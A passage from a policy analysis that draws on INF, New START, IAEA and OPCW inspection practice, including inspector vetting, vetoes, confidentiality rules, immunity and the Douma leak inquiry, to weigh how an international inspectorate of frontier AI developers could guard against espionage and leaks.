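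That does not show that any of them collected intelligence beyond what the treaty allowed. The agency needed people who spoke Russian and understood Soviet weapons, and in 1988 nearly all such Americans had learned these things by watching the Soviet military. An AI inspectorate would have a similar problem, because many of the people who can judge whether a developer's network would withstand a foreign intelligence service have probably worked for an intelligence service. This would be true of candidates from neutral countries too.

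American counterintelligence worried most about the resident inspectors. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Soviet intelligence had agents and listening equipment on both coasts but none in the middle of the country, and they did not want Magna to become its first base there. A Soviet engineer might buy ordinary electronics in a local shop and turn them into an eavesdropping device in his private rooms, which American guards could not enter.

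The FBI was responsible for counterintelligence against the Soviet inspectors in the United States. The American teams that received them included counterintelligence officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*, and the Soviets grumbled about how thoroughly the Americans searched their baggage.

Ritter also describes a plan to protect the Americans at Votkinsk from recruitment. While working on counterintelligence at the agency under a senior FBI agent, he proposed random polygraph tests for everyone posted there and three counterintelligence officers who would rotate through the site. The secretary of defense approved the plan, but Colonel Douglas Englund, one of the two site commanders, thought it was lunacy. Lajoie settled the dispute by taking one polygraph test himself and then quietly ending the polygraph programme. Englund had to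 accept the three officers, but on condition that he chose them and they worked for him.

The Americans left short inspections out of this plan because they thought the visits were too brief, and the teams too closely controlled, for the Soviets to recruit anyone. If they were right, an AI agreement could considerably reduce the risk of recruitment by limiting inspectors to visits of a day or two instead of posting them at a data centre. Short visits would do less to protect secrets, because an inspector may need only a few minutes to memorise a weakness in the network, while recruiting an engineer may take months.

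Ritter wrote his account, a tribute to Englund, almost thirty years later, so the details of the dispute rest largely on his memory. Neither he nor the Los Angeles Times names an inspector whom either side caught spying at Votkinsk or Magna. There is even less public information about START I and New START, and neither government appears to have published how many inspectors it refused or recalled, or why. There may have been few cases, or both governments may have preferred to handle them quietly.

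### Reciprocity

Each side had inspectors in the other's country and could respond in kind if the other treated its people badly. Equal treatment of the two resident teams was a daily concern at Votkinsk, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* lists it among the main topics of the first weeks. According to the Federation, Soviet officials there often asked how their colleagues in Utah were being treated, and American commanders often flew to Magna to see for themselves when they went home. One of Ritter's tasks was to coordinate with the FBI office in Salt Lake City on the same question.

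Reciprocity can restrain the inspected state, because obstruction at one site invites obstruction at the other. It can also discourage inspectors from overstepping openly, but it does much less to deter spying that nobody notices. It also doesn't make the exchange equal, since a state with more to hide loses more from the same inspection. The United States had to accept and watch a Soviet team in Utah in order to have its own inspectors at Votkinsk.

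The hardest test was a dispute over CargoScan, a large X-ray machine for rail cars leaving Votkinsk. It seems to be the sensor that Coe and Vaynman credit with making the INF inspections acceptable. According to Ritter, it arrived late, mostly because of American delays. In March 1990 the Americans declared it ready without Soviet agreement, and the Soviets refused to let them scan cars declared to contain SS-25s. Three missiles left unscanned. The Americans called this a treaty violation, while the Soviets called the American actions an illegal intrusion and at one point sent a bill for the delay.

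Senior officials flew in from both capitals, but Ritter says the inspectors and their Soviet counterparts found the solution themselves, thanks to the trust they had built over many months. He may be right, but a counterintelligence officer would still have reason to worry about those friendships, because recruiters also begin by winning trust.

Reciprocity also works only if both states have comparable things to inspect. Brazil and Argentina, which both had nuclear programmes, later built a joint agency on the same principle. The United States and China could offer each other access to their frontier AI developers, but a country without such developers would have nothing equivalent to put at risk.

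### How New START ended

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were for places such as storage sites, repair facilities and test ranges. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011, and the two governments extended it for five years in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

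The two sides had already halted inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and inspections never resumed. Ritter recounts in *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right* that Russia suspended all inspection activity in August 2022, soon after President Biden called for talks on keeping the treaty alive. Russia relied on a clause that let a state temporarily exempt a facility in exceptional circumstances, and applied it to all its inspectable sites at once. The examples in the analysis for the Senate had been an air base supporting a military operation and a site damaged by a natural disaster, and according to that analysis exemptions should be infrequent.

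Russia's stated reason was that Western restrictions on visas and flights, imposed after its invasion of Ukraine, prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia. The United States denied that anything was preventing Russian inspectors from coming.

In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the whole treaty. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and called it absurd for the United States to expect to inspect Russian nuclear sites at the same time. He was surely trying in part to pressure Washington over Ukraine. But if his accusation was sincere, he also feared what inspectors might learn, since details of a base are more dangerous in a rival's hands when the base is under attack. Escorts and covers could not have removed that fear, because New START's inspections were meant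 to confirm which weapons were at the base. That June the United States revoked the visas of Russia's inspectors.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's weapons limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to let inspectors back in. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, almost six years after the last inspection.

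## The IAEA: international staff whom the inspected state may refuse

New START let a state keep out a rival's inspector only on narrow grounds, such as an earlier expulsion. A state that the IAEA inspects can reject any inspector, or later withdraw its acceptance, without giving a reason. It has this power even though the inspectors work for an international organisation and may not take orders from governments. The states that wrote the rules evidently did not think the inspectors' formal independence was enough protection.

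The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The United States and China, the most likely parties to an AI agreement, are nuclear-weapon states and open only the facilities they choose to offer.

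### Who the inspectors are

The IAEA's Statute requires the Agency to hire mainly for efficiency, technical competence and integrity. Its secondary considerations are each member's contributions to the Agency and recruiting as widely as possible across the world. The Statute does not set fixed shares of staff posts for rival blocs, an issue that test-ban negotiators argued over for years. Aparo writes in *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* that more than 900 people from 95 countries work on safeguards, some as inspectors and others in technical support and analysis.

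This spread makes it hard for any one government to fill the department with its own people. It also gives dozens of governments a citizen inside, and an intelligence service may need only one cooperative official in the right post.

Staff may not seek or receive instructions from outside the Agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The Statute requires integrity but no background check, and it is hard to see who could carry out a thorough one. An international organisation has no police or intelligence files of its own. The candidate's government has such files, but it may have recruited him as a spy.

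Governments direct the Agency collectively. In an interview with Gevorgyan in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (2026), the nuclear expert Tariq Rauf pointed out that member states fund the Agency and instruct its Director General. They do this through the 35-state Board of Governors. The ban on instructions is meant to stop any one government from using an official for its own purposes.

Many inspectors also have reasons to stay on good terms with their own governments. The Statute requires the Agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, and most professional staff work on fixed-term contracts. An inspector who expects to return to a national laboratory or ministry in a few years may hesitate to refuse their government a favour, even if they are not formally on secondment.

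The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) leaves governments another source of leverage over their citizens who work for the Agency. A government can call them up for national service unless it has approved their names on a list of exempt staff. For those not on the list, the Agency can only request a temporary deferment. The agreement also requires the Agency to tell every government that is party to it which officials are entitled to immunity. Border guards and courts need this information to respect the immunity, but it also gives intelligence services a list of people to approach.

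Member states provide and pay for some of the people who work at the Agency, known as "cost-free experts". They mostly develop equipment, write software or analyse information, and generally do not inspect. The arrangement has much the same weakness as secondment, since the expert's pay depends on his government. A person who builds a system for handling safeguards data could also learn more than an inspector who visits a single plant.

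The 1959 agreement gives immunity to outside experts whom the Agency sends on inspections, so its drafters expected that some inspectors might not be staff. But the later rules on designation refer only to Agency officials. An AI inspectorate that relied on borrowed experts would need to decide early whether those experts could enter a developer's site or read the files.

### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

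The Statute only requires the Agency to consult a state before designating inspectors for it. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also requires the state's consent.

Under paragraph 85, the Director General writes to the state with the candidate's name, qualifications, nationality, grade and any other relevant details. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts the candidate. If the state accepts, the Director General may designate the inspector. The letter is more useful for screening than a START I list because it includes the candidate's qualifications and grade.

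Under paragraph 9, a state can object to an inspector when the Agency proposes them or at any later time, and the Agency must then propose somebody else. Neither paragraph requires the state to give a reason or evidence, or limits how many inspectors it can refuse.

Most states rarely use this power. According to an IAEA guide for governments (2014), most accept its proposed inspectors simply by not objecting, and the Agency treats silence as consent. Under the Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, an inspector formally counts as accepted unless the state rejects him within three months. Many governments probably trust the Agency's choices, and some must lack the means to investigate long lists of foreigners. The veto therefore protects a small country with a weak intelligence service less than it protects a large one.

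A state can also delay an inspector it has accepted. INFCIRC/153 requires the state to grant visas "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline, while the Additional Protocol sets a deadline of one month. The Agency usually has to name the inspectors before a routine inspection, at least 24 hours ahead for plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and at least a week ahead for most others. It may carry out some routine inspections unannounced.

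The state may send escorts to accompany the inspectors, but the escorts must not delay or impede them. The IAEA's rules therefore give a state more control than New START did over who the inspectors are, but less over what they do after they arrive.

INFCIRC/153 also limits how much time inspectors can spend at each plant. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly maximum in inspector-days is

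30 × √E

where E is the amount of material the plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater. The unit is the "effective kilogram", which for plutonium is simply a kilogram. An inspector-day is up to eight hours of access for one person. The maximum can never fall below 450 inspector-days, so the formula matters only above 225 effective kilograms. At 900 kilograms it gives 900 inspector-days. Four times as much material thus allows only twice as much inspection.

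These are upper limits, and the Agency must keep actual inspections to the minimum it needs. Still, the limits are high compared with New START's 18 short visits a year for a whole country. IAEA inspectors can get to know a plant and its staff well, which helps them notice unexplained changes but also gives them more chances to recruit someone.

Cameras and seals can reduce the number of visits, but inspectors still need to check them. Sokolski's *IAEA Inspections and Safeguards* cites a 2005 internal audit that found cameras had blacked out for more than 30 hours on 12 occasions over six years. The Agency discovered the blackouts only when inspectors visited the sites and collected the recordings.

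If a state repeatedly refuses inspectors and the refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. The Board may tell the state to take urgent action. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing, it can report the state to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board may also cut off Agency assistance, and the General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator. None of these bodies can make the state accept a particular person.

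Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center and thinks safeguards are too weak, objects in a slide title that "Inspectors are approved by the inspected". This describes the rule fairly, but most states stay silent when inspectors are proposed, so in practice they rarely choose them. The rule becomes a problem when a state under suspicion makes full use of its right to refuse inspectors.

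### Iran's use of the veto

Iran has refused inspectors more than once. In 2010 it objected to two who had recently worked there. Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, told the Board that he had learned of this "with great regret". According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints new head of inspections*, he said that Iran's repeated objections to inspectors who knew its nuclear facilities hampered the inspections.

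The damage was greater in 2023, when Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors at once. Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. Those removed included experts with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology", the process that makes uranium suitable for reactor fuel or, if taken further, for bombs. Grossi called the withdrawal disproportionate and unprecedented but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

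Nasser Kanaani, the spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, publicly explained the refusal by accusing Britain, France, Germany and the United States of abusing the Board for political purposes. At a recent Board meeting, the four governments had initiated a statement accusing Iran of failing to meet its safeguards commitments. Kanaani did not say that the inspectors had leaked anything. Iran may have privately suspected them of spying, but a state that needs no reason to refuse inspectors can do so to punish other governments for their votes.

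The Agency could propose replacements and still had other inspectors for Iran, which makes this kind of refusal hard to challenge under paragraph 9. Because inspections continue and the number of inspectors may even recover, the Board has to judge whether losing particular people impedes the work. A new inspector can count uranium cylinders on a first visit, but it takes longer to learn a plant well enough to notice that its piping has changed in the past two years.

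A state that uses its veto to keep out spies will also keep out competent inspectors, because finding a violation takes much the same knowledge as stealing a secret. An engineer who understands centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, can tell the Agency what a new arrangement of them means, but can also tell an intelligence service. If a government refuses everyone who could understand its secrets, the remaining inspectors cannot check very much.

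AI security would make this harder. Many qualified candidates have probably worked for an intelligence service, which would give the inspected state a plausible reason to refuse them. An agreement could limit the number of unexplained refusals each year, or let a state refuse individuals only if it accepted others with comparable skills. Under either rule, the state would have to admit some inspectors it suspected of being agents.

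### Refusal by nationality

A state may prefer to refuse all inspectors of a particular nationality. It then needs to know nothing else about each inspector, and INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to tell the state an inspector's nationality before the state accepts or refuses them.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed to generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. It had none with the United States, so it could keep refusing American inspectors, and the American government still agreed to the terms. Iran also agreed to let the number of designated inspectors rise to between 130 and 150.

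That was a reasonable exchange, because each refusal does less harm to an inspectorate with a large pool of inspectors, and the United States could accept inspections without its own citizens as long as other competent people went. The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI, because fewer countries have experts who know how a frontier developer works. If China refused Americans and their allies, and the United States refused Chinese and Russians, the inspectorate might struggle to find qualified people whom both governments would accept.

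Refusing a nationality also protects a state less than it seems to, because designation lets the state veto the inspectors who enter the country but not the analysts in Vienna who work on what they bring back. Iran can keep an American inspector out of its enrichment plants, but INFCIRC/153 does not let it stop an American analyst from reading the results if the analyst's duties require it.

### What leaves the site

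The best way to limit what those analysts can leak is to send less information to Vienna. INFCIRC/153 allows the Agency to require only the minimum information it needs. If a state regards some of a plant's design information as particularly sensitive, it can ask inspectors to examine it on the state's own premises. The documents then stay in the country, as long as inspectors can readily see them again.

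According to the 2014 guide, inspectors compare the drawings with the actual building and may photograph rooms or measure them with a laser. They look for ways somebody could divert material or misuse the plant, so what they learn is fairly close to a list of weaknesses. Sensitive drawings and photographs can stay at the plant in the state's physical possession, under IAEA seals, so that inspectors can tell at their next visit whether anyone has changed or replaced them.

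An AI agreement could use the same arrangement. A developer's network diagram and list of unfixed weaknesses could stay at its own site, in a sealed cabinet or on a sealed, offline computer. Inspectors could return to check whether the developer had fixed each fault. The inspectorate would have no central archive of weaknesses for a hacker or disloyal employee to copy, although the inspectors would still know what the sealed records contained.

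When information does go to Vienna, the Agency must take "every precaution" to protect industrial secrets and may not pass what it learns from safeguards to any state, organisation or person. Within the secretariat, only staff who need the information for their safeguards duties may have it. Under an older set of rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), each staff member has a personal duty not to disclose confidential information to anyone except the Director General and colleagues whom the Director General has authorised.

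As an exception, the Agency may give the Board specific information about safeguards in a state, to the extent necessary for the Agency's work. The Board consists of governments, and the Statute reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A rival can therefore receive some of the findings officially, without recruiting anybody. The inspectorate could hardly do its job without this exception, since it reports cheating to the Board, but an AI agreement would need to settle how much technical detail should accompany an accusation.

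Protecting information was a major issue when states negotiated the Additional Protocol in 1996 and 1997, and *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) has a chapter on it. The protocol requires the Agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, which must include rules for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically, so the governments whose secrets are at stake have some control over it.

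The protocol also provides for "managed access", which lets a state keep inspectors from seeing commercially sensitive details or information that would help someone build a weapon, provided they can still answer the question that prompted the visit. The state might, for example, cover a control panel or remove papers from a desk.

In September 2026, Iran alleged that IAEA confidentiality breaches had exposed information later used to sabotage its nuclear facilities, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026).

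### Who could prosecute a leak

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a draft AI treaty in November 2025. In it, MIRI claims that staff face criminal penalties for leaks. For the IAEA this is true only in some circumstances, because the Agency has no criminal court and its Statute does not make disclosure a crime. The Agency can discipline or dismiss an official, but only a state can imprison one.

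To prosecute an official for a leak, a state would need some connection to the case and a law that covered the leak. The obvious candidates are the inspected state, the official's home state and Austria, where the Agency has its headquarters. The prosecuting state would also have to deal with the official's immunity.

Under the 1959 agreement, officials are immune from legal process for what they say, write or do in their official capacity. A court might well decide that this immunity does not cover an inspector who sells a plant's drawings to an intelligence service, because that is not part of the job. A careless remark to a colleague or a disputed passage in a report would be a much harder case.

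An inspector on a mission also has further protection, as far as his work requires it. The inspected state may not arrest or detain him, seize his baggage or interfere with his papers. He can use codes to communicate with the Agency and receive papers in sealed bags. These rules prevent a government from detaining an inspector because he found something embarrassing, but they also make it difficult to catch a spy with the evidence on him. The agreement allows a state and the Agency to negotiate security precautions for papers and communications.

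The Agency must lift an official's immunity when it would impede justice and lifting it would not harm the Agency's interests, but the Agency itself decides whether both conditions hold. A government that suspects abuse must first consult the Agency. If they cannot agree, the dispute can go to the International Court of Justice, whose opinion both sides must accept. A state that wins may withdraw the abused privilege, but not in a way that stops the Agency from carrying out its main functions.

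Expulsion is also slow. A state cannot expel an official for his official activities. It can expel an ordinary official for abusing his privilege of residence in activities outside his job, but only after the foreign minister has consulted the Director General and approved the order. The Director General may also appear in the proceedings on the official's behalf. A government that wants an inspector gone can much more easily withdraw his designation.

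Some states have kept more power over their own citizens. The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), a record of states' reservations, shows that Burkina Faso accepted the agreement on condition that Burkinabe officials and experts would have no immunity on its territory. It could therefore prosecute a Burkinabe inspector who came home after leaking information, if its law made the leak a crime. The same reservation would also let a government threaten an honest inspector who refused to pass it information.

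A home state will probably protect an agent who leaked on its orders, and it may also welcome disclosures it did not order. Roger Richter, an American inspector, resigned in 1981 and testified to the US Senate about the weakness of safeguards in Iraq.

Dismissal is therefore the only penalty an inspectorate can be sure of imposing, and it can be mild. The United Nations Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1566* (2025) describes how the UN administration removed an employee of its staff pension fund for harassment, unauthorised outside work and disclosing confidential, commercially sensitive information to the media. He received compensation in place of notice and a termination payment, and then challenged the decision. The prospect of losing a job would deter an ordinary employee from gossiping about a developer's security, but a government that wanted the model weights could easily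 replace an agent's lost salary.

An AI agreement could do better by requiring every party to criminalize such leaks and to prosecute or extradite offenders. It could also waive inspectors' immunity in advance for deliberate disclosure. It would then need a neutral way to decide whether a charge was genuine, because otherwise the inspected state could falsely accuse any inspector who found a violation.

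### The Trilateral Initiative

Secrecy rules and penalties assume that inspectors are allowed to see secret information. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on a way to inspect nuclear material without revealing such information to inspectors. Both countries had plutonium and highly enriched uranium left over from the Cold War. They wanted to let the IAEA confirm that this material would never return to weapons, but some of it was still in the form of weapon components whose shape, mass and exact composition were secret.

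American and Russian inspectors came from countries that already knew how to build advanced nuclear weapons, but IAEA inspectors came from all over the world, and most of their countries had no such weapons. An IAEA inspector who learned how a component was made could take home knowledge that his government lacked. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make nuclear weapons, so the two governments could not rely on the inspectors' promise of confidentiality alone. In this case, bringing in a neutral body increased the danger because it let more people near the secret.

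The designers responded by keeping the component inside a closed container while detectors measured the neutrons and gamma rays coming from it. A computer behind an "information barrier" compared the measurements with agreed thresholds to check whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether there was more than a stated minimum. The inspectors saw only a green or red light for each question, not the radiation spectrum, from which an expert might have worked out details of the design.

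Both sides then had to trust the device. The owner of the material had to be sure that it did not secretly record or transmit anything, and the IAEA had to be sure that it would not show green for an empty box. Either side could cheat the other if it had sole control of the device, much as with the satellite receivers used at missile silos. The designers planned for the two sides to examine the device together, and for it to be tested on unclassified material whose properties everyone could know.

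The three parties finished the main technical and legal groundwork in 2002, including a model agreement, but neither government brought it into force. The Initiative showed how neutral inspectors might verify an object without learning its secrets, but not whether the two governments would trust the arrangement in routine use with real weapon components.

It worked in theory because the inspectors' question could be reduced to a few measurable properties. The same may be true of some questions about AI. A device might one day confirm that the weights on a computer match a registered model, or that a training run used no more than an agreed amount of computing power, and display only a yes or a no. No such device can yet determine whether a developer's defences would hold.

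The Initiative also suggests that the safest choice of inspector depends on the kind of secret. A rival with its own frontier developers may have little to learn about training models in general, while an inspector from a country without them might learn a good deal. But the rival is the riskier inspector when the secret is a weakness in a developer's security, because it is the most likely to exploit it.

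### Enrichment plants and technology holders

Enrichment plants raise the same problem, because the design of a centrifuge is valuable both to commercial competitors and to any country that wants a bomb. Inspectors still have to enter the centrifuge halls to check that the operator has not rearranged the machines to produce weapon-grade uranium.

In the early 1980s a group of states with an interest in centrifuge enrichment, including the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, worked out an approach with the IAEA in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Inspectors would do most of their work outside the centrifuge halls and enter them on a limited number of unannounced visits each year. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its plant in Resende, and the Agency eventually agreed to inspections that left most of each machine out of sight. Limits on inspectors'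 time in the halls and on what they can see there apply to all of them, so they work even against a spy whose nationality arouses no suspicion.

A state could go further and admit only inspectors from countries that already have the technology, since they would have less to gain from seeing it. Neither the Statute nor INFCIRC/153 contains such a rule, but a government could achieve the same result by refusing everyone else, because it learns each candidate's nationality and need not explain a refusal. It is unclear whether any enrichment plant has formally limited access this way.

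For AI, a rule of this kind would bring back inspectors from rival states, whom an international secretariat is supposed to replace. The United States and China have most of the frontier developers, so the technology holders inspecting a developer in one country would mostly come from the other. They would work under international contracts, but they would have the expertise to understand exactly what they saw.

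## The OPCW: secrecy rules and what happened when they were broken

OPCW inspectors see many secrets that belong to private companies, as inspectors of AI developers might. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, they visit both military sites and civilian plants that handle chemicals that can be used in weapons. A visit to a plant can reveal how a company makes a product, what it sells and to whom. To reassure companies and governments, the treaty's drafters wrote what are probably the most detailed secrecy rules of any arms control inspectorate. The OPCW enforced them against two former inspectors after an internal document about Syria appeared online in 2019.

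### What the staff promise

The main rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. It has the same legal force as the treaty's main text, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on an American government website. The OPCW's permanent staff, called the Technical Secretariat, may not pass what they learn about a member state to "any State, organization or person outside the Technical Secretariat". This bars inspectors from telling their own governments what they have seen, whereas New START inspectors were supposed to do so.

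Inspectors may request only the information their task requires, and they may not record unrelated information they come across by chance. For example, an inspector looking for a banned chemical who notices an unusual catalyst on the next production line may not write it down, but will probably remember it.

Each staff member also signs a personal secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The treaty's annex separately forbids disclosure after the job ends, with no time limit. A former inspector who discloses secrets in the sixth year after leaving therefore still breaks the treaty's rule, but may no longer be breaking the agreement.

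Five years is probably long enough to keep a list of weaknesses in an AI developer's network secret, since the developer should have fixed them by then. It may be too short for what an inspector learned about people who still work there, or for a chemical process that stays valuable for decades.

The annex also frees the OPCW from liability for any breach of confidentiality by its staff. A company that lost a trade secret through an inspector could not claim damages from the organisation, and the rules leave governments to arrange any compensation. An AI agreement that copied this clause would expose developers to a much larger risk, because a developer could lose most of what it owns if a leak led to the theft of its model weights.

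### Three levels of secrecy

Member states set out the details in a Policy on Confidentiality of more than sixty pages, which the OPCW (2017) revised in November 2017. The policy divides confidential information into three levels according to the harm that disclosure could do to a state, a company or the treaty itself:

- "Restricted" information could be prejudicial if it got out. Routine confidential letters between a government and the secretariat are an example.
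- "Protected" information could cause substantial damage. This level includes inspection reports and unpublished details of production processes.
- "Highly Protected" information could cause serious damage. Examples are process diagrams, plans and photographs of a site, chemical samples and detailed customer lists.

The state that supplies a piece of information chooses its classification level. If inspectors learn something sensitive that nobody has classified, they must treat it as Highly Protected until the state decides otherwise. Nearly everything in an inspection of a developer's security would belong at that level.

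A document's classification level determines how staff must protect it. Access depends on whether a person needs the document for their work, and rank alone is not enough. A formal description of each job sets out what confidential information the holder may see. Access to Highly Protected information also requires written permission, case by case. The secretariat must log each time somebody opens a confidential file.

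The secretariat must also notify a state at least 30 days before it lets an employee read confidential information about that state. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW gives the inspected state a formal veto over analysts at headquarters, but the OPCW's notice gives a government time to check the employee's name against its intelligence files and complain.

Much of the most sensitive material never reaches headquarters. Site plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant, much as under the IAEA's rules. The secretariat tries to store its own files in a form that does not identify the plant. Inspectors give the inspected state a copy of the material they take away, and they may not remove information it considers confidential without either giving it a copy or getting its consent.

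The policy also covers traces of chemicals that inspectors might accidentally carry out on their clothes and equipment, which a laboratory could analyse later. Inspectors may therefore have to change clothes, clean their instruments, leave personal belongings outside or, as a last resort, abandon equipment at the site. The equivalent for AI inspectors would probably be using a laptop that never leaves the data centre.

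Member states routinely receive one another's declarations, including confidential ones, so that they can judge whether others are complying with the treaty. A rival government therefore lawfully obtains some confidential information, which it must protect according to its classification.

Stricter rules apply when information goes beyond the OPCW and its members' governments. The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, can publish general facts about the treaty's operation. He can release confidential information about a state if that state agrees. Otherwise, the Conference of all members or the smaller Executive Council decides. The Director-General must first draft a proposal, try to obtain the state's written consent and remove details the recipient does not need. The release can be as limited as showing a document on a screen during a meeting.

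### Who may inspect, and for how long

Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the secretariat sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors, with each person's name, nationality, rank, qualifications and professional experience. Unlike the START I lists, it gives enough detail to help a government spot a former intelligence officer. But nearly every country belongs to the OPCW, so the list also gives dozens of intelligence services the names of people worth recruiting.

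A state has 30 days to refuse any inspector on the list and need not give a reason. If it doesn't respond, everyone on the list counts as accepted. The state can object later, but the objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once the secretariat has notified a state of an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone named on the team, so it cannot wait to see who is coming and then reject an inspector who might find something.

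If refusals leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the work, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council. The rules do not explicitly allow the Council to impose a particular inspector, so a determined state can still keep out the most knowledgeable inspectors, as Iran did with those from the IAEA.

Like the IAEA's Statute, the Confidentiality Annex requires integrity but does not describe a background check, so the governments that receive the list are probably responsible for much of the vetting.

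The general inspection rules do not exclude any nationality, although a state can refuse every citizen of a country one by one. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection, and neither state's nationals may serve on that inspection team.

The accusing state can, however, ask to send its own observer with the neutral inspectors. If the inspected state grants him access, he may see confidential information, and the government that sent him must make sure he can be penalized for leaking it. Negotiators of an AI agreement with the same arrangement would need to decide whether to allow an observer at inspections of a developer's security at all, since the accuser might be the country the developer most fears.

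Officials of the inspected state may escort the inspectors and must be present when the inspectors interview a plant's employees. As under New START, these rules make it harder for an inspector to sound out a possible recruit.

The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years of service. This prevents a foreign agent from collecting secrets there for a whole career, but the organisation loses inspectors once they have become good at the work. Like IAEA inspectors on fixed-term contracts, they also have a reason to stay on good terms with their own government or the industry they inspect.

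The limit also increases the number of people outside the organisation who know its secrets. In an inspectorate of 140 people who each stayed exactly seven years, 20 would leave every year. At any time, 100 former inspectors would still be within the five years covered by their secrecy agreements, and others would no longer be covered. In AI, a good inspector could easily go on to work for a rival developer, and might use what he had learned without handing over a document.

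The seven-year limit has had exceptions. Of the two inspectors in the Douma case, one first worked at the OPCW for about eight and a half years and the other for about thirteen and a half, and both rose to team leader. The organisation later rehired them at a lower level, which suggests that it still needed some of their experience.

### From suspicion to punishment

The Director-General must investigate if there is "sufficient indication" that someone has broken the secrecy rules, or if a member state alleges a breach. Breaches include any unauthorised disclosure, even a careless one, and ignoring the rules in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nothing gets out.

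After a preliminary review, the Director-General can close the case if the evidence, even if true, would not support a finding. Otherwise, investigators collect documents and interview witnesses. Employees must cooperate, but investigators may not coerce anyone. Meanwhile, the Director-General may cut off a suspect's access to files, stop their pay or suspend them. If the inquiry takes longer than three months, he should send an interim report to those entitled to the full results.

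The final report must assess how serious the breach was, including whether it was deliberate, what damage it caused and who gained from it. The possible consequences depend on who was responsible.

| Who decides | Who can face a penalty | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General | Serving staff | Discipline under the staff rules |
| Director-General | Former staff | Written censure, a ban on re-employment, or loss of financial entitlements |
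| National court, if the Director-General waives immunity | Serving or former staff | Whatever that country's law provides |
| Executive Council | Member states | "Further action", which the policy does not define |
| Confidentiality Commission | Member states and the OPCW | Mediation and recommendations; a binding decision only if two states in dispute agree to one |

The Director-General can consider waiving immunity only if the breach is serious, investigators have established who was responsible, and the leak has caused damage. That person can appeal. Any prosecution depends on national courts, as with the IAEA, though the OPCW has a clearer procedure for getting a case to them. The policy calls on member states to make prosecution possible but leaves them to decide whether their courts have jurisdiction.

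The Confidentiality Commission mainly handles disputes between a member state and the OPCW over breaches of confidentiality. It can also hear a dispute between two states if both states choose to use it, or a dispute that the Conference refers to it. If a state complains of a leak and is dissatisfied with the Director-General's report, it can ask the Commission to consider the case.

The Commission has 20 seats, four for each of five regional groups, and its members serve in a personal capacity. The OPCW lists 19 members for 2023 to 2025, including citizens of Russia, Ukraine, China, Iran and Britain. Members may consider a case impartially, but some come from countries with an obvious interest in it. If mediation fails, the Commission can usually only report the facts and recommend what to do next. It cannot fine a state whose intelligence service recruited an inspector, or order that state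 to return the information it gained.

### The Douma documents

In April 2018 the OPCW sent a Fact-Finding Mission to Syria to investigate an alleged chemical attack on 7 April in Douma, near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria that month in response to the alleged attack. The mission's final report, in March 2019, supported the view that a chemical attack had taken place.

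About ten weeks later, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published on its website an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma. It argued that somebody had more likely placed the cylinders there by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which would suggest that the scene was staged.

The Director-General put his deputy, Odette Melono, in charge of an inquiry. In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Melono (2020) told member states that two outside investigators had helped her. The outsiders had to sign secrecy agreements too. The team interviewed 29 people between July 2019 and February 2020.

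The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two men Inspector A and Inspector B. *Questions of Confidentiality*, a chapter on Al-Bab, a website highly critical of the men's supporters, identifies them as Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan. According to Al-Bab, the OPCW extended the inquiry to Whelan after WikiLeaks published further documents.

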